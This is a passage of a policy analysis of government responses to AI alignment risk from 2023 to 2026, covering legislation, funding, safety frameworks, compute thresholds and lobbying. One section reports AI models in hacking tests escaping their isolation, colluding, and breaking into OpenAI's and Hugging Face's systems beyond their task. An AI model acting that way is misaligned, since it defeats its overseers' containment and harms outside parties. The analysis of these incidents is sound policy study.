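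The bill dealt with the core problem more directly than any law Congress had considered. The department would have looked for loss of control and for "scheming", in which a model deceives people about its aims. It would have recommended permanent rules to Congress based on its tests. The programme would have expired after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An incrementalist would want these features, although compulsory testing with such penalties would have been a large step.

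That same month, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would have let people sue developers for harm from defective AI products. An earlier, much milder bill would have given the American testing institute a statutory basis. It cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI already in use. A ban would be a large step, but developers could comply by not building the banned systems, which does not require knowing how to align them.

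Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. It did legislate on AI when the harm was familiar. In April 2025 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent, and President Trump signed it in May. Within two years of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had both made laws about sexual deepfakes but none about frontier models.

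### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed summits in Seoul and at Bletchley, the first of which had been called the AI Safety Summit. Most of the news from Paris was about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models.

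US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He said little about the danger itself, and did not argue that it was unreal or that researchers had solved alignment.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement. It commended the work of the earlier summits on safety and noted the promises companies had made there, but it focused on access to AI, jobs and energy use and did not mention loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, which is nearly the opposite of rejecting safety.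 Three days later it renamed its safety institute to emphasise security.

The Paris summit is good evidence that alignment had become a lower international priority. Scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had published their first international report less than two weeks earlier, partly to inform the leaders attending, but the closing statement included little of it. The summit is weaker evidence about national policy, because the statement was not binding and the EU's duties for frontier-AI developers took effect that August as planned.

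### How much public money went to alignment?

Funding is a more direct test than speeches, because an unsolved technical problem most obviously needs research. Britain has the largest fund explicitly for alignment, the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, for an average of £450,000 per project.

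The projects address the core problem. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With present methods, developers cannot predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. If the new method works for large models, developers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

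Not all of the £27 million is public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, which leaves at most £21.4 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several charities are also among the funders. Some of the rest comes from other governments. Canada's contribution supports four projects with up to $165,000 a year each, as Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, explains. (CIFAR is a Canadian research organisation that runs the research programme of the country's AI safety institute.)

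Safeguarded AI, a larger British programme, has moved away from the problem. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, backed it with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to make an AI system's work safe without having to trust its goals. A system that balanced an electricity grid, for instance, would have to supply a mathematical proof that its plan kept the grid within safe limits, and a simple program would check the proof. One team was to receive £18 million for the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

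ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The agency later dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes a toolkit for AI agents to write software and prove it correct, aimed first at cybersecurity. Dalrymple's reasons were sensible, and proofs may help people supervise AI agents that do research. But most of the £59 million now funds work on an easier, related problem, and the table below counts it separately.

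In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which covered the safety of machine learning in general. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the programme, put its size at $20 million. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards from it. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, had recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme, so taxpayers paid at most about three-quarters of the total. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) shows that the call took its last proposals in January 2024 but opened in February 2023, five months before the Senate hearing, so the programme cannot have been a response to what senators heard.

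NSF's *AI Forge*, a successor of sorts, came in June 2026. It describes joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding models' internals, keeping models under control and making them resistant to attack. These subjects are close to alignment, though the stated purpose is national security. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, puts the projects at $750,000 to $3 million each, so even ten of the largest would cost only $30 million.

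For scale, the same governments also funded AI computing, research and cyber defence. Britain promised an extra £1 billion in June 2025 to expand public computing for AI research twentyfold. The Prime Minister's Office counts £700 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI, £500 million of it from the latest budget. Canada's 2024 budget gave C$2 billion to AI computing and C$50 million to a new safety institute, both over five years. Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) puts US federal spending on AI research at $3.3 billion in 2025.

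| Country | Alignment or related research | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Alignment Project, £27 million | Extra public AI computing, £1 billion | 1,000 ÷ 27 = 37 to 1 |
| Britain | Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI, £86 million | Extra public AI computing, £1 billion | 1,000 ÷ 86 = 12 to 1 |
| Britain | Alignment Project, £27 million | AI testing, cyber defence and protection of services, £700 million | 700 ÷ 27 = 26 to 1 |
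| United States | NSF safety programme, $20 million | One year of federal AI research, $3.3 billion | 3,300 ÷ 20 = 165 to 1 |
| Canada | Safety institute, C$50 million | AI computing, C$2 billion | 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 to 1 |
| Canada | Alignment Project contribution, C$1 million | AI computing, C$2 billion | 2,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000 to 1 |

These ratios are rough. The table counts private contributions as public money, which makes governments look more generous than they were, but it leaves out alignment research by the institutes' own staff and ordinary university grants that touch on alignment. The periods also differ, and the American comparison is with all AI research, some of which concerns safety. Canada's last ratio is the least informative because its institute also funds other safety research.

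A lopsided ratio is also partly to be expected, because supercomputers are expensive, whereas a mathematician needs a salary and some computing time, and alignment researchers can use public supercomputers too. Good projects that went without money would be better evidence of underfunding. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, but some of those may have been weak.

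The amounts still look small next to what politicians said about the task. Blumenthal had compared it to the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or 100 times the NSF programme before adjusting for inflation.

### Neglected, or only underfunded?

The strict prediction of neglect is wrong for Britain, where the government put money into a fund explicitly for alignment and the fund nearly doubled in seven months. It fits the United States better. The only clearly relevant grant programme of 2023 predated the warnings and closed soon after them, and Congress did not pass the senators' own bill on loss of control.

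The claim that governments managed the problems around alignment is only partly true. They acted on deepfakes and paid for cyber defence, and familiar remedies existed for both. But Canada's bill and the European liability proposal also addressed familiar harms, and both failed. Governments that retreat from regulation in general will neglect alignment along with many other problems.

Britain offers the clearest comparison, because one party promised in a single sentence to act on both deepfakes and the most powerful AI models, and then had the same majority in Parliament to keep both promises. It banned the deepfakes within a year. After almost two and a half years, it had produced two things on the most powerful models: a research fund worth about a twenty-sixth of its spending on testing and cyber defence, and a disputed clause in a cybersecurity bill.

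## Did later steps correct earlier ones?

Incrementalism requires governments to learn from each small step and adjust the next one. By December 2026 they had changed many of their 2023–2025 measures, but rarely because of how the measures had worked. Safety frameworks and compute thresholds, which are central to most frontier laws, spread between governments faster than anyone could test them. The clearest attempts at correction came after models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

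### Four kinds of change

A correction is a change that officials make to a measure because evidence has shown a fault in it. An extension expands a measure, for instance to more developers or with more money, without evidence of a fault. A weakening keeps the measure but makes it demand, cover or reveal less, while a repeal ends it. A correction can make a measure stricter or looser, so whether a change counts as one depends on the reason for it.

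| Change | Kind | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments cover more companies and models, September 2023 | Extension | Officials changed the coverage before the promises had been tried |
| Trump revokes the US reporting duty, January 2025 | Repeal | He complained of burdens, but cited no fault in the survey |
| British institute stops working on bias, February 2025 | Weakening | A new government had different priorities |
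| Chinese guide to assessing chatbots becomes a national standard, April 2025 | Extension | It covers the same 31 kinds of risk with a higher formal status |
| Britain's alignment fund grows from £15 million to £27 million, by February 2026 | Extension | More money went into the same programme |
| New York drops its ban on dangerous releases, March 2026 | Weakening | Governor Hochul found the law vague, but it had not taken effect |
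| British testers build harder practice networks, 2026 | Correction | The existing network was too small and weakly defended |
| US testing centre signs up three more developers, May 2026 | Extension | The same voluntary testing reached more companies |
| US testing centre has to pause its public reports, June 2026 | Weakening | Officials feared misuse of advanced models, and the public learned less |
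| EU delays its rules on high-risk uses, July 2026 | Correction | Consultations showed that technical standards were late |
| California proposes wider incident reporting, November 2026 | Correction, if enacted | A real break-in had not met the reporting threshold |

Of the three corrections, only the Californian proposal would change frontier developers' duties in response to how an earlier rule had worked. The other two did not affect those duties, because the British testers were improving their own tests, which needed nobody's permission, and the European delay concerned uses such as recruitment software.

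Some of the labels are debatable, since officials can have several reasons for one change. The table probably also undercounts corrections, because agencies seldom announce minor ones, such as rewording a questionnaire.

### Safety frameworks: from company practice to law

Anthropic began using the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before governments at the Seoul summit persuaded companies to promise frameworks of their own. The three frameworks METR compared in August 2024 all set thresholds, described tests and gave conditions for stopping, so governments had reason to think companies could write these documents. But no company had publicly halted a model under its framework, so there was much less reason to think companies would follow them when that required large sacrifices.

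The Seoul promise did produce published frameworks to learn from, though METR's December 2025 comparison shows that they were uneven. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, but only seven included a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without such a plan, a developer might call a model safe because its testers had not tried hard enough. Companies also chose to cover different dangers. Meta and G42 both covered hacking and biological threats, and Meta also covered chemical ones, but neither covered loss of control. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware and discrimination.

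The European Code of Practice of July 2025 corrected some of these faults. Developers that follow it must cover loss of control, for example. They must also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest tier of risk, which gives the authorities time to prepare (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

The central idea, setting thresholds for what a model can do, became law without a comparable test. Both the Code and California's SB 53 rely on these thresholds, but nobody had shown that a company would notice in time when a model crossed one.

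California could not learn much from the EU, because Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Code appeared and almost a year before the Commission could enforce the duties behind it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts who advised him, drew instead on empirical research, history, modelling and simulations. SB 53 did fix a known weakness of the Seoul promise, which was that no government could enforce it.

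Other states then copied California. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's in March 2026, less than three months after SB 53 took effect. By October, Illinois had also enacted a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it generates evidence for later policies. But New York and Illinois legislated before California's first official summary of incidents, due in January 2027, so they could not use it.

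When states copy the same model, developers can follow one set of rules, and officials can compare the reports they receive. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will become even harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions. But any mistake in the shared model will be repeated in every state that adopted it.

The idea has also reached China, though not as a legal duty. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, and see a global convergence on them. That convergence shows that companies and governments with very different politics find the idea acceptable, but it is weak evidence that frameworks prevent harm, because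 most of them are based on the same few company documents.

### How the compute threshold aged

Lawmakers wanted to identify dangerous models before anyone had built them, and training computation seemed to make this possible. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add computation and data. Models with lower error also tend to be better at practical tasks. The largest training runs also require scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so officials can track who is able to do them (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Few companies can afford such runs, so regulating them keeps the burden off small firms and ordinary users.

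The threshold therefore used the computation spent training a model as a proxy for what the model could do. Better algorithms made this proxy less reliable by letting developers get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth as many. A rule that starts at 10^26 would miss the newer model even though it would be just as dangerous.

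Reasoning models further weakened the link between training computation and capability. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they can often solve harder problems when given more computation while they run, but the thresholds count only training computation. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed this to reasoning models.

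Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching a limit, since developers seemed to be running short of good text. This concern has held up less well. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss in response to a similar record from OpenAI, and both show loss falling over time (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The thresholds have become outdated mainly because developers now get more out of each operation.

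Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not reliably tell which models exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be important exceptions. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that they may well have exceeded the 10^26 threshold. If so, the threshold still covers the models that worry governments most. According to a clarification relayed in the same discussion, Anthropic's figures already include the later stages of training, so a stricter count would not bring the other models above the threshold.

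Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one model above that threshold. The law could therefore cover Anthropic but not most of its new models, and Anthropic would not have to publish the required reports on the models that weren't covered. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of Anthropic's new models.

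Biden's order set an interim training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. California, New York and South Korea later adopted the same number, and Hawley and Blumenthal put it in their 2025 bill. Most of them did so after better evidence about algorithms and reasoning models was available.

None of these governments is known to have changed its compute threshold since. New York kept 10^26 when it rewrote its law in March 2026, and removed a separate test based on the cost of computing. The EU's threshold is still 10^25, although the Commission can change it without a new statute. Early versions of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

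Lowering the threshold would only partly fix the problem. It would also cover older, less efficient models that pose little danger, and further progress would soon make it outdated again. A Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of how much computation it used. A spending threshold has a similar flaw, since better algorithms also lower the cost of reaching a given ability.

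OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set themselves limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Loss reflects what a model has learned rather than what its developer spent, so more efficient training would not undermine the limit in the same way. But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan welcomes Pachocki's contribution but accepts that a loss-based limit has drawbacks that companies would need to mitigate.

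Knowing who owns large computing clusters is still useful to regulators, because computation is, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the evidence is against using a fixed number of training operations to decide which individual models are dangerous. Governments had that evidence and the means to act on it, at least in the EU, but they did not change the number.

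### Feedback from the break-outs of 2026

The break-outs between July and September 2026 gave governments their strongest feedback so far. In the most serious known case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got round the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, add that the models had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, and by November California's government was referring to "dozens" of recent incidents.

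These events put the public measures to an actual test. The models pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended, which is a practical example of misalignment. But the developers had asked for hacking and, in OpenAI's case, had reduced the safeguards. The incidents are therefore good evidence that developers could not contain their models, but weaker evidence that the models had lasting goals of their own.

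They also showed that safety frameworks that concentrate on when a company may release a model give little protection while the model is being tested. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has to draw out its full abilities, which is why OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. The test can therefore become the most dangerous point in the model's development.

California's response is the clearest correction. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom's September order followed alarm over the incidents and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. Two months later, the Governor of California published recommendations that would:

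- have the state, instead of each company, set baseline safety standards
- require independent testing throughout training, development and release
- widen incident reporting
- require companies to have verified plans for shutting models down, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency
- let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

Several of these proposals match faults the incidents had revealed. SB 53 had not required a report of the Hugging Face hack, so the proposals would require wider reporting. The models had escaped before release, so outsiders would start testing models during training. The proposed power to order a shutdown would go further than the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Newsom's announcement attacked Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, and he had political reasons to act, but a purely political gesture would not have needed to match the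 faults so closely.

Other governments made smaller changes. Britain proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament and planned a way to report near misses. The White House obtained a promise about break-ins in its voluntary Accord, and NIST announced guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, but Congress had passed no law in response by early December. The European Commission used its existing powers to question the companies.

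Some measures that arrived after the break-outs were not responses to them. The EU had set the start of enforcement, 2 August 2026, two years earlier. The White House finished its secret framework for testing models' hacking ability in August because Trump had set the deadline in June. California's new laws on independent verification organisations and AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as bills in 2025, before any of the incidents, though Newsom's order told agencies to put them into effect faster. New York has not revised the definition of an incident that it copied from California.

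None of the corrections that the break-outs prompted had become binding by early December 2026. Five months is a short time to write a law, and incrementalism does not require immediate corrections. OpenAI argued that governments should agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could prepare for safety bills the legislature had not yet passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to sign the bills.

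## Did the lack of a solution cause the small steps?

Alignment was unsolved everywhere between 2023 and 2026, so the lack of a solution cannot explain why the EU passed a binding law for frontier developers and Britain did not. At most it explains why most of the governments covered here did less about alignment than about related problems such as hacking and sexual deepfakes, though other causes could have produced the same pattern. The lack of a solution probably influenced what governments asked developers to do, but lobbying, party politics and doubts about the danger seem to have had more influence on whether the rules were binding.

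### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| No known solution | A government acts firmly on AI dangers with a known remedy and weakly on alignment, even when the companies, parties and procedures are the same |
| Scientific uncertainty | Governments act more firmly when evidence of danger improves, although nobody has found a remedy |
| Company lobbying | Officials drop the clauses that companies object to, soon after they object, and keep equally difficult clauses that companies accept |
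| Competition with China | Governments go easy on their own developers while restricting Chinese ones |
| Change of governing party | Measures change soon after elections, whatever the evidence |
| Institutions that make large laws difficult | Large laws on every subject stall in the legislature, while officials who can act alone take large steps |

California's legislature removed yearly audits from SB 53 after industry lobbying, but methods for auditing frontier models were also immature. Either could explain the removal, and the law's final text would be the same in both cases.

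Political institutions are the easiest explanation to check, and they explain little outside the United States. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants, while the EU needs agreement between its Parliament and its member states. Yet the EU passed the strictest law on frontier models, and Britain passed none. Institutions are a more plausible explanation in the United States, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Even there, Congress passed one binding law on an AI harm.

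### Sexual deepfakes: a harm with a known remedy

Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in the Senate in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, and the House approved it almost unanimously that April. The act criminalises non-consensual intimate images and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a removal procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't comply.

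A month after this vote, the same House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its members were willing to impose binding duties for one AI harm while trying to prevent them for many others. A known remedy might explain the difference, because American copyright law had used a similar notice-and-removal procedure since 1998. Neither the difficulty of passing laws nor a general dislike of regulation can fully explain it.

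However, the comparison is unfair because sexual deepfakes differed from alignment in almost every respect relevant to the rival explanations, and the vote cannot show which difference mattered. Deepfakes had identifiable victims who could describe what had happened to them, whereas loss of control was still a forecast. Nearly every state had already made it a crime to share real intimate images without consent. Large technology companies supported the bill, the First Lady campaigned for it, and removing images would not slow anyone's AI research.

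The remedy was also incomplete. An image can spread widely in 48 hours, and the Act does not stop anyone from offering software that makes such images. Congress accepted a workable but partial measure, and by that standard it could also have accepted compulsory testing of frontier models, for which Hawley and Blumenthal had written a bill.

A known remedy was not enough to get other proposals passed. Canada's AI bill and the European liability directive both failed, although they dealt with harms that lawyers understood. They lacked the broad support that politicians and companies gave the Take It Down Act.

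The American testing centre allows a closer comparison, because the companies, the governing party and the agency are the same for every danger. Its remit covers hacking but not alignment, as we would expect if officials avoided the problem with no solution. But AI-assisted hacking had no complete remedy either, and the remit's focus on "demonstrable" risks suggests that officials doubted the danger from misalignment.

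### Export controls on AI chips

The US government took much larger steps when it saw AI as competition with China. In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department agency that also ran the survey of AI developers, began to require licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker versions that stayed within the limits. A year later BIS rewrote the limits to cover those versions too, a correction of the kind Lindblom described.

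In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirements to most of the world and, for the first time, to the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration withdrew this extension in May, before companies had to comply with most of it. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted their own exports of chip-making machines in 2023.

American officials imposed the controls over Nvidia's objections, without knowing how much AI would add to China's military power or whether the controls would push China to develop better chips of its own. Uncertainty and a powerful company's opposition therefore do not always prevent a large step. The explanation based on competition predicts this pattern, in which the government imposed strict limits on a rival while asking its own developers mainly for promises and reports.

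This comparison is also unfair. The president already had broad legal authority over exports, so Congress did not need to pass a law. Licensing was a familiar technique, and only a few companies make the chips and machines, which are easier to track than software. Part of the cost fell on foreigners who could not vote in US elections. The controls were also easier to undo than most large steps. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker AI chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said that it could sell a much stronger one. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for such sales, so company influence may have taken effect late rather than failed.

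The controls also show that a government does not need a solution to alignment to take drastic action. It could, for example, limit how much computation its own developers use until they can demonstrate control over their models. Such a limit would require difficult measurements and new legal powers, but not a method for aligning AI. Governments lacked a strong measure that would have let development continue quickly and safely. Strong action would therefore have slowed development, which gave a government that feared falling behind China or upsetting its companies more reason to avoid it.

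The fear of falling behind is hard to separate from lobbying. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that campaigns against corporate power, argues in *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* that companies use the "race" metaphor to discourage governments from delaying them. A minister who mentions China may be worried about China, repeating a company's argument, or both.

### "We do not yet understand it"

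The break-outs of 2026 gave governments better evidence of danger but no new way to make AI safe, and California, Britain and the White House all responded with new measures or proposals. If the lack of a solution had been the main obstacle, it would have remained. The responses therefore fit better with the view that scientific uncertainty about the danger had kept the earlier steps small, although officials may also have been reacting to public alarm.

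Britain had changed course in a similar way before. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, examined the alarm that followed the release of popular AI models in late 2022 and early 2023. Policymakers came to see AI as a threat to humanity, and the perceived crisis led them to change how they governed it, although they had no remedy for the threat.

More evidence may not settle every doubt. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and compared the premises behind opposing ones. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current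 state of the technology but not on how soon more dangerous abilities would arrive. The study covered podcast guests rather than ministers, but if officials have similar doubts, tests of existing models can reduce them only so far, and a government that waits for experts to agree may wait indefinitely.

This makes it hard to tell whether "we do not yet understand it" is a reason or an excuse. An official who means it should fund research, say what evidence would justify a law, and reconsider when that evidence arrives. Sunak gave this reason for not rushing to regulate. He funded an institute to study AI but did not say what finding would change his mind. By December 2026 the institute had learned a great deal about what models could do, which removed that objection, but Reynolds, a minister in a later government, still rejected a testing law for a different reason, the fear of losing access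 to the models.

Newsom looks more consistent, because he asked for evidence in his veto message, commissioned experts to supply it and then signed a law, although he also had political reasons for his decisions. In Paris, Vance cited the fear that regulation could kill the industry, not a lack of knowledge. That fear would be a reason to avoid strict rules even if alignment were solved.

Of the stated reasons, Hochul's best fits the explanation that the lack of a solution caused the small steps. Her complaint that the first version of the RAISE Act was vague makes sense because nobody could measure how likely a model was to escape control, so nobody could say when that risk became "unreasonable". A developer can obey the disclosure rules that remained without knowing how to make its model safe.

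### How much did companies influence policy?

The prediction of neglect comes from Kingdon's framework, which can also describe company influence. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) used the framework in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* to examine how large technology companies act in each of its three streams. In the problem stream, companies hire leading researchers, fund academic work and own platforms where people discuss what governments should worry about. In the policy stream, they own digital infrastructure, so proposals that use it seem cheap and feasible. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance politicians and recruit former officials.

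Kingdon thought that the streams were largely independent, but Khanal and colleagues conclude that companies active in all three are undermining that independence. That makes his theory harder to test on AI. Suppose officials reject compulsory audits as impractical because companies have told them so. Lobbying would then have caused the lack of a workable proposal, and the two could not be treated as separate explanations. The study develops a theory and illustrates it with examples, so it shows how companies could influence decisions but does not measure how often they changed one.

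The same researchers extended the argument in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026). In an August 2026 feature by the National University of Singapore (NUS), Taeihagh said they had expected more clashes between companies and governments but saw a growing "symbiosis", because governments wanted AI for their own work and large companies controlled most of the leading models. He also thought competition between the United States and China made both less willing to regulate their own firms. Still, he thought states were far from passive and public anger could still defeat a company.

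Interviews support a more cautious view. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. Experts in 15 interviews said companies influenced which subjects reached the agenda, and those in 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out smaller competitors, but most did not think capture had already happened in the United States. The interviews took place before California's veto, the repeal of the reporting duty and the Accord, so the experts might have answered differently later.

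The number of lobbyists working on AI has grown. Tanglis and O'Grady of the consumer group Public Citizen reported in *Generative Influence* (2026) that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues. That figure measures effort, and opponents of a proposal can lobby as hard as its supporters without changing the result.

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) tried to match companies' demands to changes in the text of the EU's AI Act to find out whether lobbying worked. Wang traced the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023, using drafts, official statements, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings. Until June 2023, EU legislators held to strict duties for all general-purpose models despite heavy lobbying by American companies. The European developers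 Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha then became more involved and worked with their own governments. France, Germany and Italy moved towards lighter rules, and the deal reached in December kept substantial binding duties only for a small number of the most capable models.

The timing fits lobbying, and no change in alignment science during those six months explains it. It also fits competition, since governments listened to Mistral and Aleph Alpha partly in the hope that Europe would have its own AI companies. Wang credits these smaller firms with more influence than the American giants, whereas *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, said Big Tech had heavily influenced the debate. On either account, companies weakened the law but did not stop the EU from imposing its largest duties on frontier models, so lobbying explains some of the law's content better than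 it explains why the EU passed the law.

Public comments, the most visible form of lobbying in the United States, may matter less than people think. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone let companies control what regulators know. This finding does not extend to private meetings, where a company may have less competition for an official's attention.

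### How AI policy became partisan

A change of party is the best explanation for the repeal of Biden's reporting duty, but it explains much less elsewhere. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed. In opposition, Labour promised a law on frontier models, but it dropped the idea in government. Hawley, a Republican, co-wrote the strictest testing bill in Congress, and senators of both parties voted almost unanimously to protect state AI laws from the moratorium.

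AI was not a clearly partisan subject at first. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and received answers from 129, in 44 states. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. However, 67% of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer methods, compared with only 38% of the Republicans.

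The researchers also studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022, reading testimony and voting records to see when members split by party. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and obtain their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants whom AI had screened. Some Republicans opposed the amendment, even though it had no means of enforcement. Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen a mild rule as a first step toward stronger ones, while Republicans may have accepted it to avoid them.

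In Idaho, the lack of a solution itself seems to have mattered. A 2019 bill would have required proof that software used in pretrial release decisions was free of bias. Legislators disagreed about whether bias was the problem and whether anyone could carry out such a check. They removed the requirement and unanimously passed a law that opened the software to public inspection. The head of a bail-industry group, who helped draft the bill, argued that transparency was worth having whether or not anyone could solve the bias problem. California and New York later made a similar move from preventing harm to disclosing risk. Even this small case has several causes, though, because the bail industry stood to lose business to the software.

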